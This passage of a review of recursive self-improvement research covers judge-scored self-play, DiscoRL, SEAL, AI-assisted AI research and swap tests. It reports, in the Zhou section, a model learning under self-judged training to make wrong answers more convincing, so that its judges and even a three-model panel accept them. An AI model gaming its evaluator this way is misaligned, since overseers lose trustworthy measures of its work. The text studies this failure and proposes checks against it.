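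If β = 1 in their formula and each round starts from the latest model, three rounds with a fixed judge raise the original probabilities to the fourth power. When the judge is always the current model, each round squares the latest probabilities, so three rounds raise the original ones to the eighth power. In the earlier example, where a common mistake starts at 50% and the correct answer at 20%, three rounds leave the correct answer at 2.5% with the fixed judge and 0.07% with the updated one. If the correct answer had been the most likely at the start, its probability would have approached 100% faster with the updated judge.

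A real loop can fail in a similar way. Chen and colleagues' census of self-improvement studies includes an example from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered GSM8K questions, accepted or rejected its own answers, and trained with DPO on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer. Its accuracy was low because it had to answer tersely with its usual reasoning switched off. Zhou also checked the final answers against an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw.

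The judge's pass rate on the test questions rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The pass rate has two parts:

> pass rate = accuracy × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Before self-play, 21% of the answers were correct. The judge accepted 96% of those and 65% of the wrong ones, or 72% of all answers. After self-play, in one of the three runs, about 20% of the answers were correct, and the judge accepted about 97% of those and 91% of the wrong ones, or about 92% of all answers. Almost the whole increase came from wrong answers, because the judge had already been accepting nearly all the correct ones.

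The model's wrong answers became more convincing to the judge during self-play. When Zhou used the original judge throughout, on a smaller set of questions, that judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before self-play and 89% after, so a more lenient judge can't explain the increase. In a control run that rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead, the judge's scores didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so training on the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

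Other judges made the same mistakes. Gemma-3-12B, from a different developer, accepted 76% of the wrong answers before self-play and 92% after, and the larger Qwen3-14B went from 57% to 77%. Even a panel that accepted an answer only if three models from different families agreed went from 44% to 55%. Training against the whole panel didn't help, since the policy learned to produce wrong answers that all three models accepted.

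The judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging, versus 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. This works because the same model solves 93% of these problems when allowed to reason, so its own answers are close to an answer key. As a training reward, this kind of judging kept false acceptances at zero, which stopped the false gains, but accuracy hardly changed.

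The inflation appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model as both policy and judge. It cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the Qwen model could reason, its accuracy was about 84%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest when the policy still gets most answers wrong, which is also when improvement is most wanted.

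These shared errors affect evaluation as well as training. Chen and colleagues give a simple formula for what happens when the final test uses a judge related to the one inside the loop:

> measured gain − true gain = λ × (rise in the training judge's bias)

The bias is how much the training judge overrates the system's answers, and λ is the fraction of that bias the final grader shares. If training raises the bias by 20 points and λ is 0.5, the test overstates the gain by 10 points. Grading with a program that checks the result fixes this, but using new test questions doesn't.

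### Training on the work of a team

An ambitious recent loop of this kind is MASS, which Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*. It trains Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on long research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. Copies of the model work as a team under a written *workflow*, which sets each helper's role, its instructions, what it must report back, and the order of the work.

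Each cycle has two stages. In the first, the model writes a workflow, runs it, compares the result with the best so far, and uses its own feedback to write the next workflow. In the second, it runs the best workflow for each task 18 times, ranks the results in a tournament it judges itself, and trains on the records of the top 15. The researchers remove the workflow from the main prompt before training, so the model has to learn to organize the work without it.

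After two cycles, the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token as the original on four research benchmarks. The scores themselves, along with those from two programming benchmarks, show a more mixed picture:

| Benchmark | Graded by | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench (out of 10) | Two language models | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (out of 1) | A language model | 0.053 | 0.067 |
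| ScienceAgentBench | Running the program | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| DSBench (1 = best human) | Hidden test data | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tests | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests | 62.6% | 61.1% |

The largest relative gains are on the two benchmarks that language models grade. A bias shared by the graders and the model could explain this, but a more ordinary explanation is that the trained model finishes more of its work. On MLR-Bench, the model has to deliver a research paper, and a missing paper scores zero. The original model delivered 31 of 60 papers, and the trained model delivered 50. The average score of the delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88, though the two sets cover different tasks. The model therefore seems to have got better at finishing papers, which is a real improvement but a narrower one than doing better research.

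Much of the first cycle's gain also came from using an ability the model already had. The original model hardly ever used helpers unless told to. On 11 of the researchers' own tasks, outside judges preferred the trained model's work to the original's 62% of the time, but 53.5% of the time when both models were told to organize a team.

### Did MASS produce a better improver?

Lee and colleagues say the trained model "subsequently acts as a better optimizer and evaluator", meaning it writes better workflows and judges results more accurately. If so, the loop would be improving the model's ability to make further improvements.

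They test the first half of this by having the original model carry out both its own workflows and those found by the model from the first cycle. Outside judges preferred the results of the later model's workflows in 64% of comparisons. The same model did the work in both cases, so better execution can't explain the difference. When the later model carried out its own workflows, the figure was 80%, so execution had improved as well.

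This is close to a swap test, but it doesn't isolate skill at writing workflows. Each version of the model also carried out and judged its own trial workflows during the search, so the later model could have found better ones because it was better at either of those jobs. It had also trained on eight of the 12 tasks and may partly have reused what it learned from them. The test also compares only the workflows. To show that the later model is better at producing a successor, one would train fresh copies of the original model on the records from each set of workflows and compare those copies.

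The evidence that the model became a better judge is its agreement with two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%. The increase is large, but the model may share the outside models' mistakes. Chen and colleagues point out that one of the outside judges also wrote the researchers' tasks. A better judge may not have been what the loop needed most, since replacing only the judge with GPT-5.5 sped up the search less than replacing both the judge and the workflow writer.

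MASS therefore gives fairly good evidence that the first cycle improved the workflow search as a whole. It doesn't establish which role was responsible, or that the improvement leads to better successors.

### From proof checkers to self-assessment

A July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, which Chen and colleagues compare with their own census, ranks judges by how strongly they verify a result, from formal checkers such as Lean down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. It reports that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the judge is strong. It attributes failures, such as loops that confirm their own mistakes or lose variety, to judges that are too weak.

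The main cases fit this pattern. AlphaProof could train for a very long time against Lean, while R-Zero, which relies on the solver's own majority vote, peaked after a few rounds. But the survey classified papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts and made only qualitative assessments of how good the feedback was, so it didn't measure how much a better judge adds. Areas with formal checkers also differ in other ways. Gains are easier to demonstrate there, and AlphaProof used far more computing power than R-Zero.

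A judge's place in the ranking depends on its method as well as on the judge itself. In Zhou's experiments, the same model was nearly useless when it scored an answer it was given, but reliable when it solved the problem first. That method requires the judge to be able to solve the problem and compare final answers, so it is hard to apply to a research paper or a cover letter.

Even the strongest judge checks only what it is set up to check. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the theorem was worth proving, so self-guided self-play added a language model, the Guide, to score relevance. The survey likewise treats choosing what is worth evaluating as a separate problem that its ranking doesn't cover.

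## Systems whose learning rule is itself changed

KataGo's learning rule improved from run to run because its developers kept rewriting it. In a few other systems, a machine does part of the rewriting, but people still wrote the process it follows.

### DiscoRL: a learning rule stored in a network

Most learning rules in reinforcement learning are formulas people worked out by hand. DQN, for example, trains a network to estimate how much reward will follow each action. If an action earns 1 point and the network expects 5 more from the next position, the target for that action is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. The factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers often adapted such algorithms from other kinds of machine learning, even though those algorithms don't suit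 reinforcement learning very well.

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) learned a rule from data on simple tasks, such as small grid worlds, and the rule also worked on Atari video games. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this on a much larger scale. The learning rule in their system, DiscoRL, is itself a neural network, called the meta-network.

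The meta-network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent then updates its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets. The meta-network thus acts as a teacher, but it also replaces the loss function, which AlphaZero's designers fixed in advance.

Each agent makes some extra predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify, and the meta-network determines what they should track. By the end, some of these predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's future choices would be.

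An outer process trains the meta-network:

1. Many agents learn at once, each in its own game and all by the same meta-network. It starts with random weights, so at first it is a useless rule.
2. The outer process measures how much reward the agents earn after their updates.
3. It works backwards through those updates to find how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would have changed the reward. This is the *meta-gradient*.
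4. It adjusts the meta-network in the direction that raises the reward, and the agents go on learning by the new rule.

If θ stands for an agent's weights, η for the meta-network's weights and R for reward, the two kinds of update are

> agent: θ′ = U(θ, experience; η)
>
> learning rule: η′ = η + a · ∂R(θ′)/∂η

where a is a small constant. A toy version shows the effect. Suppose an agent has a single weight w and earns a reward of 10 − (w − 2)², so the best value of w is 2. The learning rule moves w by η times the slope of the reward. A new agent starts at w = 0, where the reward is 6 and the slope is 4. If η is 0.1, the first update moves w to 0.4 and raises the reward to 7.44.

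The reward after one update is 10 − (4η − 2)². Its slope at η = 0.1 is 12.8, so with a = 0.01 the outer process raises η to 0.228. A fresh agent using the new rule goes from 6 to 8.82 in its first update. It starts from the same place as the first agent and does the same amount of training, so the rule itself has improved. In DiscoRL, η is all the weights of a network instead of one number.

### Benchmarks, transfer and cost

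Oh and colleagues discovered the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They tested it on ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks, neither of which they had used to discover it. They then added both sets to the training environments to produce a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

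Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on several hard benchmarks. The discovered rules also worked for agents that had many more weights and trained on much more data than the agents used to discover them. The rules were stronger when discovery used more environments, more varied environments and more total experience.

Disco103 is a learning rule and doesn't play any game itself, whereas each of AlphaZero's networks is tied to one game. A new agent trained with Disco103 starts from random weights and learns its game from scratch. It inherits only the learning rule from earlier agents.

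Discovering such a rule takes a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores, and that Disco57 reached its best version after about 34.2 billion steps of play. That is enough play to train 171 agents for 200 million steps each. If the new rule halved the experience needed for such a run, it would have to train 342 agents to save as many steps as its discovery used. A widely used rule could easily train that many, but a system that discovered a new rule for every run would use more steps than it saved.

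Gaspard, an independent researcher, also compared Disco103 with the hand-written DQN in a small test. The agents were small networks that took a short list of numbers as input instead of images, and each trained for 4 million steps. The table gives average scores over five agents. Its two middle columns show Gaspard's own rule before and after its discovery run.

| Game | DQN | Gaspard's rule, untrained | Gaspard's rule, trained | Disco103 |
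|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −499 | −227 | −97 |
| LunarLander | 188 | −185 | 47 | 94 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 150 | 178 | 220 |
| Qbert | 409 | 161 | 282 | 874 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 75 | 189 | 441 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six games. This doesn't contradict the DeepMind results, since Disco103 was discovered using agents that mostly learned from images and trained for up to 200 million steps. But a rule discovered under one set of conditions may lose its advantage under another, and a formula like DQN's is easier to adjust by hand.

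Gaspard's own rule came from a much smaller discovery run of about 225 million steps. The training games were 16 random neural networks that generated states and rewards, so nobody had to design a game. The trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games in the study, including the six in the table. The untrained version is a weak baseline because it is a random network, and agents using it on the generated games did no better than agents choosing at random. The improvement was also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than the untrained rule's average.

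A different problem appears when several agents learn together. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) paired an agent trained by Disco103 with a partner that was also learning. In a short navigation task, the pair's score rose by 1.07. But when the trained agent played with the original version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The partner had apparently adapted to an agent that had become slightly worse. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a popular human-designed method. In the cooking game Overcooked, Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for MAPPO.

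### The process that changes the rule

In DiscoRL, people chose the outer process, including the environments, the design of the meta-network, the meta-gradient and the use of reward as the measure of success. These parts do not improve when the discovered rule improves.

The definition of recursive self-improvement in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) requires a system to improve its *inductive bias*, the preferences that guide the choice among policies that fit the experience equally well, and also to revise the function that updates those preferences. DiscoRL does the first, if the inductive bias includes the learning rule, but not the second, so it doesn't yet meet this definition.

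Oh and colleagues don't describe using a discovered rule to discover the next one. The code that accompanies their paper, Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL*, can start a discovery run from an existing rule instead of a random one, but the same hand-written process would still adjust it. Luo and Li likewise adapted learned rules to tasks with partners, producing 48 versions. Their best results with scripted Overcooked partners came from an adapted rule, so a later rule can build on an earlier one, although the earlier rule doesn't help make the changes.

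A discovered rule trains agents that choose actions in a game, so using it to train a meta-network would take some work. Researchers would have to treat the choice of targets as the action and the agents' later success as the reward. Feedback would be very slow, since a target chosen early in an agent's life may not improve the agent's results for millions of steps.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data and settings

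A language model can influence its own training more directly by writing instructions for it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SEAL, in which the model is given a new text or task and writes such an instruction, called a *self-edit*. The system fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, then tests the updated model. It uses the self-edits that lead to good results to train the model to write future ones.

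In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read a short passage and wrote a "self-edit", a list of statements that follow from the passage. After fine-tuning on both, it answered questions about the passage without access to it. Each round of training the model to write self-edits used 50 passages, and the model wrote five self-edits for each. The researchers tested every self-edit three times to reduce the effect of luck, kept the best, and fine-tuned the model to write more like them.

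The table shows accuracy after two rounds. In the last column, the model trained on 200 passages together.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and statements from the original model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and statements from SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

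A small model thus learned to write study notes for itself that were at least as useful as those of a much larger one. This is partly because the reward measures how much the model learned, whereas Absolute Zero's measures how difficult the material was. Calculating the reward takes a lot of computation, since each one requires fine-tuning and testing a model. One round took 750 such trials and about six hours on two H100 GPUs.

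The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% may not come entirely from better self-edits. The same model writes the self-edits and learns from them, so two rounds of training may also have made it better at learning from them. Training the original model on the SEAL-trained model's self-edits would separate the two effects. The trained model's self-edits also tended to be more detailed, and asking for longer ones helps too. But training on self-edits added a similar amount when the prompt already asked for longer ones, so length doesn't explain the whole gain.

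In this experiment the model chose only its data. In a second experiment it also chose training settings, which brings it closer to changing its own learning rule. The tasks were ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion weights, chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, which words to count in the loss, and which altered copies of the examples to add, such as rotations.

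After one round of training on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before training. Without fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles. A human-designed configuration solved all eight, but the researchers had picked puzzles that a good configuration could solve. Since that one configuration works for every puzzle, the model may have learned a single good configuration rather than how to fit the settings to each puzzle.

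SEAL's gains also flattened quickly. On the passages, it overtook GPT-4.1's statements after two rounds, and further rounds brought diminishing returns. The outer loop, which trains the model to write self-edits, is ReST-EM, the same fixed form of expert iteration that Singh and colleagues used for mathematics. Zweiger and colleagues tried more elaborate reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, but found them unstable. The outer loop makes the model better at choosing training settings, but Zweiger and colleagues chose the learning rate and number of passes for the loop itself.

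### Forgetting

A system that repeatedly updates itself also has to retain what it learned before. Zweiger and colleagues fine-tuned SEAL on a series of passages, one at a time, and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as updates accumulated, but it never collapsed.

Training on self-edits did not discourage this forgetting, because each reward came from a test on the current passage alone. A self-edit that damaged everything else the model had learned would have scored as well as a harmless one that taught the passage equally well. Small losses also compound. If each update erased 3% of what remained from an earlier one, only about 54% would be left after 20 updates.

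STaR and the original ReST-EM don't accumulate such damage, because they restart from the original model in every round. A system meant to take in new information for years can't restart this way unless it keeps all its old training data. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalizing forgetting in the reward, but they didn't test this.

### Learning without changing the weights

A network trained by an ordinary, fixed rule can also develop a learning rule of its own. Researchers often study this with *bandit problems*, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying them out against sticking with the best one so far. In a "restless" bandit, the payoffs drift, so an option that was good earlier may be poor now.

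*Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* describes an experiment with four options. The player is a recurrent network, which carries a memory, a list of numbers, from one choice to the next. During training, an outer loop adjusts the network's weights over many different bandit problems. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network problems that people had also played. From then on, the only thing that could change was the memory:

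> new memory = f(old memory, latest choice and payoff; fixed weights)

A hand-written bandit program might keep an estimate for each option and move it 30% of the way towards each new payoff from that option. If the estimate is 60 and the option pays 40, the new estimate is 54. The programmer has to choose the 30%, whereas in the recurrent network, training determines how strongly a surprising payoff changes the memory, and the resulting rule is not written anywhere in the code.

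Duan and colleagues called their 2016 version of this idea RL², short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The slow learning changes the weights over many tasks, and the fast learning happens in the memory within one task. AdA, the agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation* (2023), is a more ambitious successor. It trained on a vast range of tasks with rare rewards, and can adapt to many new tasks after little experience. Language models do something similar when they pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt.

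With these networks, it is harder to tell from the code whether a learning rule changes. The code for the bandit experiment would look like ordinary policy training, with a fixed loss and optimizer. Yet a network from late in training should learn a new bandit problem faster than one from early in training, which means that its internal learning rule has improved. AlphaZero's network can't learn this way because it has no memory of previous games except what training has put into its weights.

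What a network learns in its memory usually contributes nothing to the next version of the network. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, for example, the program normally sets the memory to zero at the start of every episode, and REINFORCE, a fixed rule, changes the weights. Such learning would become part of the improver only if it helped to produce training data or choose updates. For example, a language model might read the results of earlier experiments in its prompt and then design the next one.

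### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems that do research can, in principle, change any part of the improver, including the outer processes that people wrote for DiscoRL and SEAL. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a way to track this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude rated the roughly 15,000 sampled tasks behind this figure, and that none of the measured work was fully autonomous. In November, the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast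 as before. The estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when the analysis includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across analyses. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with 80% of the speed-up, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but laboratories also use compute to test research ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand this research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that counting it would bring AI's share of the acceleration below half. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55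 × compute^0.45, so doubling the effective research labour alone would speed up progress by about 46%.

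## Experiments that compare an earlier improver with a later one

Swap tests are rare. Chen and colleagues searched for preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract, and found 114 that run an improvement loop and evaluate it. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own system recursive self-improvement, and 26 of the 90 claim that the improver itself got better. Twenty-three of those 26 report a related comparison, but only 4 apply an earlier and a later improver to the same starting system with the same budget.

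### Five claims about a loop

Chen and colleagues separate five claims that a study might make, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Studies that report such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A test on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up over the rounds | Independent tests at several rounds | 27 of the 45 that make the claim |
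| The loop works again when rerun | Two or more full runs, each tested | 20 of 90 |
| The improver got better | A swap test with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that make the claim |
| The improver's gains keep growing | Repeated swap tests, with the total cost | Not counted |

A fixed improver can satisfy the first three conditions. Suppose a program trains an image classifier on more labelled photographs each round, without changing the training procedure. The classifier ends up better than it began, its test score rises along the way, and a second run from new random weights gives much the same result.

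Even the first claim is easy to get wrong. Suppose a loop scores 99 proposed changes, none of which has a real effect, and accepts a change whenever it beats the best score so far. Chen and colleagues calculate that it will accept about four of them by luck. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will end up about 5 points above the first, but a retest on new tasks would show no gain.

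The counts are a bit rough. A language model helped with the first pass of coding. It disagreed with a human coder 177 times over a sample of studies, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of those cases. The figure of 54 studies is therefore probably too high. The figure of 4 is more reliable, because an independent coder also went through the improver comparisons. The search missed work that doesn't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but a comparison set of 20 well-known papers looks similar: eight claim a better improver and one ran a swap test.

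### What the 26 studies compared

Besides the 4 full swap tests, 3 studies gave two improvers the same starting point but didn't state that their budgets were equal. Another 7 ran a frozen-improver control, and 9 compared something else, such as a changing evaluator with a fixed one. The researchers' own method did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these comparisons don't isolate the improver, and a study whose new improver lost would be harder to publish.

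One of the four swap tests, on STOP, gave a mixed result. STOP is a program that asks a language model to improve other programs and then works on its own code. Its rewritten version was a better improver than the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so the same code can be better or worse depending on the model that runs it. Another study, Sivia, applied an initial and a learned updating procedure to the same agent skill, and the learned one did better. The third test, on MASS, the system that trains on the work of a team, compared workflows, not trained successors.

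### MetaRSI-v1: two improvers for one system

The fourth experiment, from *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is the cleanest. The paper builds a system called MetaRSI-v1 around Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion weights. The system can improve the model in three ways: writing training examples from the model's past attempts, editing the prompts, memory and tools it works with, and fine-tuning its weights. A scheduler chooses which to use next and can revise how each one works. When the budget for a *term* runs out, a meta agent reads the term's full record and rewrites the scheduler's instructions. The model being improved plays all these roles itself, but hidden tests and answer keys determine which attempts succeed.

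The first term raised the average score on four programming, science and mathematics benchmarks by 10.9 points. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the resulting system and applied the original improver to one and the rewritten improver to the other, with the same budget and the same hidden test questions. The original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten improver added 7.2. The rewritten improver was ahead on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The figures are averages over five runs.

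This is good evidence that the later improver was better at improving that system. But Tan and colleagues count the resources used to rewrite the improver separately, so the equal budgets cover only its use. The rewritten improver had also learned from a full term on the same system and the same kinds of task. Some of its advantage may come from knowing what works there, and it might do no better than the original on an unrelated system.

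They then ran both versions for five terms:

| | Original improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Gain in term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total after five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |

Tan and colleagues call this compounding because the gap between the two totals widens every term. It isn't compounding in the stricter sense of gains that grow from round to round, because gains shrink on both paths and the lead that the rewritten improver adds per term falls from 2.3 points to 0.7. This fall doesn't show that the improver got worse, since the two paths have different systems after term 2 and the stronger one has less left to gain. Repeated swap tests would settle whether the improver's advantage was shrinking.

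The same pattern appeared when six leading commercial and open models improved their own prompts and tools on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Their average gains over three terms were 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. After the third, the average score was 91.3%, so the limited room for improvement probably explains much of the slowdown.

### AIDE²: a draw

AIDE² is a loop in which one AI research agent rewrites the code of another. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran it for eight days at the company Weco AI. The inner agent gets a fixed sum of money to improve the code for each machine learning or programming task, and is graded on hidden data. The outer agent reads the grades of earlier versions and proposes a rewrite of the inner agent. The loop keeps the rewrite only if the grade goes up.

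The loop accepted 7 of 99 rewrites, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. About four rewrites could have been accepted by luck alone, but the improvement is real, because the final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks.

However, the engineers' agent proposed every rewrite, so the inner agent kept changing while the improver stayed the same. To find out whether a discovered agent would make a better improver, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an *ignition test*. They had two outer agents work on the inner agent from step 47: the engineers' agent and a copy of the step-47 agent itself. Each had three runs of 50 steps.

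The runs led by the discovered agent ended at an average of 0.780, and those led by the engineers' agent at 0.782. The discovered agent neared its final level after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. Both levels of the loop are noisy, and three runs are too few to show whether a difference this small is real, but more runs would cost too much.

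The final grade may also be a poor measure for comparing improvers. If agents of this kind can score at most about 0.78 on these tasks with that budget, a good improver and a mediocre one will both end up at that score. Counting the steps needed to reach a given grade, as Wu did with compute for KataGo, would be more informative. The discovered agent looks about twice as fast by that measure, but the test would have to be repeated to establish this.

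### Hyperagents and improvement@k

A direct way to score an improver is to give it a starting system and a fixed number of tries. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, do this for programs with two parts: a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which can rewrite the code of both. The language model underneath never changes. For a meta agent M and a starting task agent A, they define

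> improvement@k = test score of the best task agent that M makes from A in k tries − test score of A

Each try may build on the results of earlier ones, and a separate set of validation tasks determines which agent counts as best. The meta agent M stays fixed throughout, because a meta agent that improved itself along the way would get credit for skills it didn't have at the start.

Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents evolve on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. They then gave the evolved agents a task they had never seen, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With 50 tries, the initial meta agent had a median improvement of 0.0 across five runs, while the evolved ones produced large improvements. Agents from the older Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses hand-written instructions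 to guide its self-modification, produced almost no improvement after the same kind of transfer.

The zero is not as bad a result as it looks. The initial task agent scored nothing because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of what the evolved meta agents did was fix the format.

Chen and colleagues don't count this experiment as a swap test, because the evolved task agent moved to the new job along with the meta agent, so the two sides began from different systems. The version of *Hyperagents* dated November 2026 largely answers this objection. It reports an ablation in which the meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit. But Zhang and colleagues chose which agents to transfer by how much their descendants had improved. The test therefore shows that a run can produce a better improver at some point, but not that its latest improver is better than its earlier ones.

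Zhang and colleagues also ran a control in which the initial meta agent wrote every rewrite. After 100 rounds, the ordinary system scored 0.710 on held-out papers, while the control still scored 0.0. On the robot task, the ordinary system scored 0.372 and the control scored 0.213. Letting the meta agent change clearly helped over a whole run, but they say that none of this establishes self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, people still wrote the rules for choosing parents and for evaluation.

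### Better data or a better training program?

When a loop changes both the policy and the way it trains, it is unclear which change raised the score. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026). Their policy controls a simulated robot arm and starts with a success rate of about 60%. In each round it attempts a set of tasks, the simulator checks which attempts succeed, and the policy trains on the results. A gate keeps the new policy only if it does at least as well as the old one in 200 fresh trials.

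The first experiment held the training program fixed for twelve rounds. In one arm the latest policy generated the training data, and in the other the original policy always did. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, on 1,000 new scenes from each of two task sets.

| Task set | Data from the latest policy | Data from the frozen first policy |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | +3.5 | −3.8 |
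| LIBERO-Spatial | +7.4 | −1.3 |

The run on frozen data levelled off early and ended below where it started. The gate should have prevented that, but 200 trials leave a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a slightly worse policy often passes. Fresh data did better in all three repetitions on both task sets. This comparison is better controlled than the DAgger comparison in Hex, because both arms began with the same policy and used the same training program for the same number of rounds.

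In the second experiment, the training program could change. Wang and colleagues started with one that trained the policy to imitate successful attempts, which tended to make the policy worse. In each of six rounds, a language model read the records so far and proposed a different program. On new scenes, the final policies' success rates were 4.3 percentage points higher on LIBERO-Goal and 3.6 higher on LIBERO-Spatial than those of policies trained with the original program throughout.

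Much of this seems to come from one decision. In the first round of five of the eight runs, the language model replaced imitation with GRPO, which was on a list of options the researchers had written. Two of the three runs that kept imitation ended with lower scores on the benchmark's official test than the matching run with the unchanged program. The language model also had two candidates per round to choose from instead of one. A random search over the same options, also with two candidates per round, gained 1.5 points on LIBERO-Goal's official test, while the language model gained 2.7, a difference well within the noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a better learning rule rescues a failing loop, but poor evidence that the loop got better at finding learning rules.

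Every round of this experiment also contains a small swap test. One copy of the current policy trains with the current program and another with the proposed one, and the gate scores both in the same trials. On LIBERO-Spatial, a cap kept the proposed program from using more computation than the original. But a single round is too noisy to trust. In one run, a proposed program won its round by 68.0% to 62.5%, yet the final policy scored 4.8 points lower on the official test than the one trained with the unchanged program.

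### A swap test for AlphaZero

Nobody seems to have published a swap test for AlphaZero-style training, in which fresh networks learn from the games of an early network and a late one. The closest result comes from outside board games: Cowsik and colleagues' test of programs from earlier and later generators. The ingredients already exist, though. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a chess run of a million training steps that saved its network every 1,000 steps, so a laboratory with such a run could do the following:

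1. Take the network saved after 50,000 steps and the one saved after 500,000, and freeze both.
2. Have each play the same number of games against itself, with the same search of 800 simulations per move.
3. Train one new network, starting from random weights, on each set of games, with the same number of updates.
4. Play the two students against each other and against a range of other programs, first without search and then with the same search for both.
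5. Repeat the whole thing with several random starts.

Early resignation could distort the comparison. In the chess run, 80% of training games ended early when the network's expected score fell to 5% or less. An early network misjudges more positions, so it would resign different games than a late one would. Playing every game to the end removes this difference.

The games themselves are a bigger problem, because a strong network's games contain few of the positions that a beginner gets into. Both teachers could instead search the positions that the student reaches, as in DAgger. This would test the teachers alone, whereas having each teacher play its own games also tests the positions those games supply. Both versions are worth running, since a late network could be the better teacher in only one of them.

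### A loop that slows down while its teacher gets better

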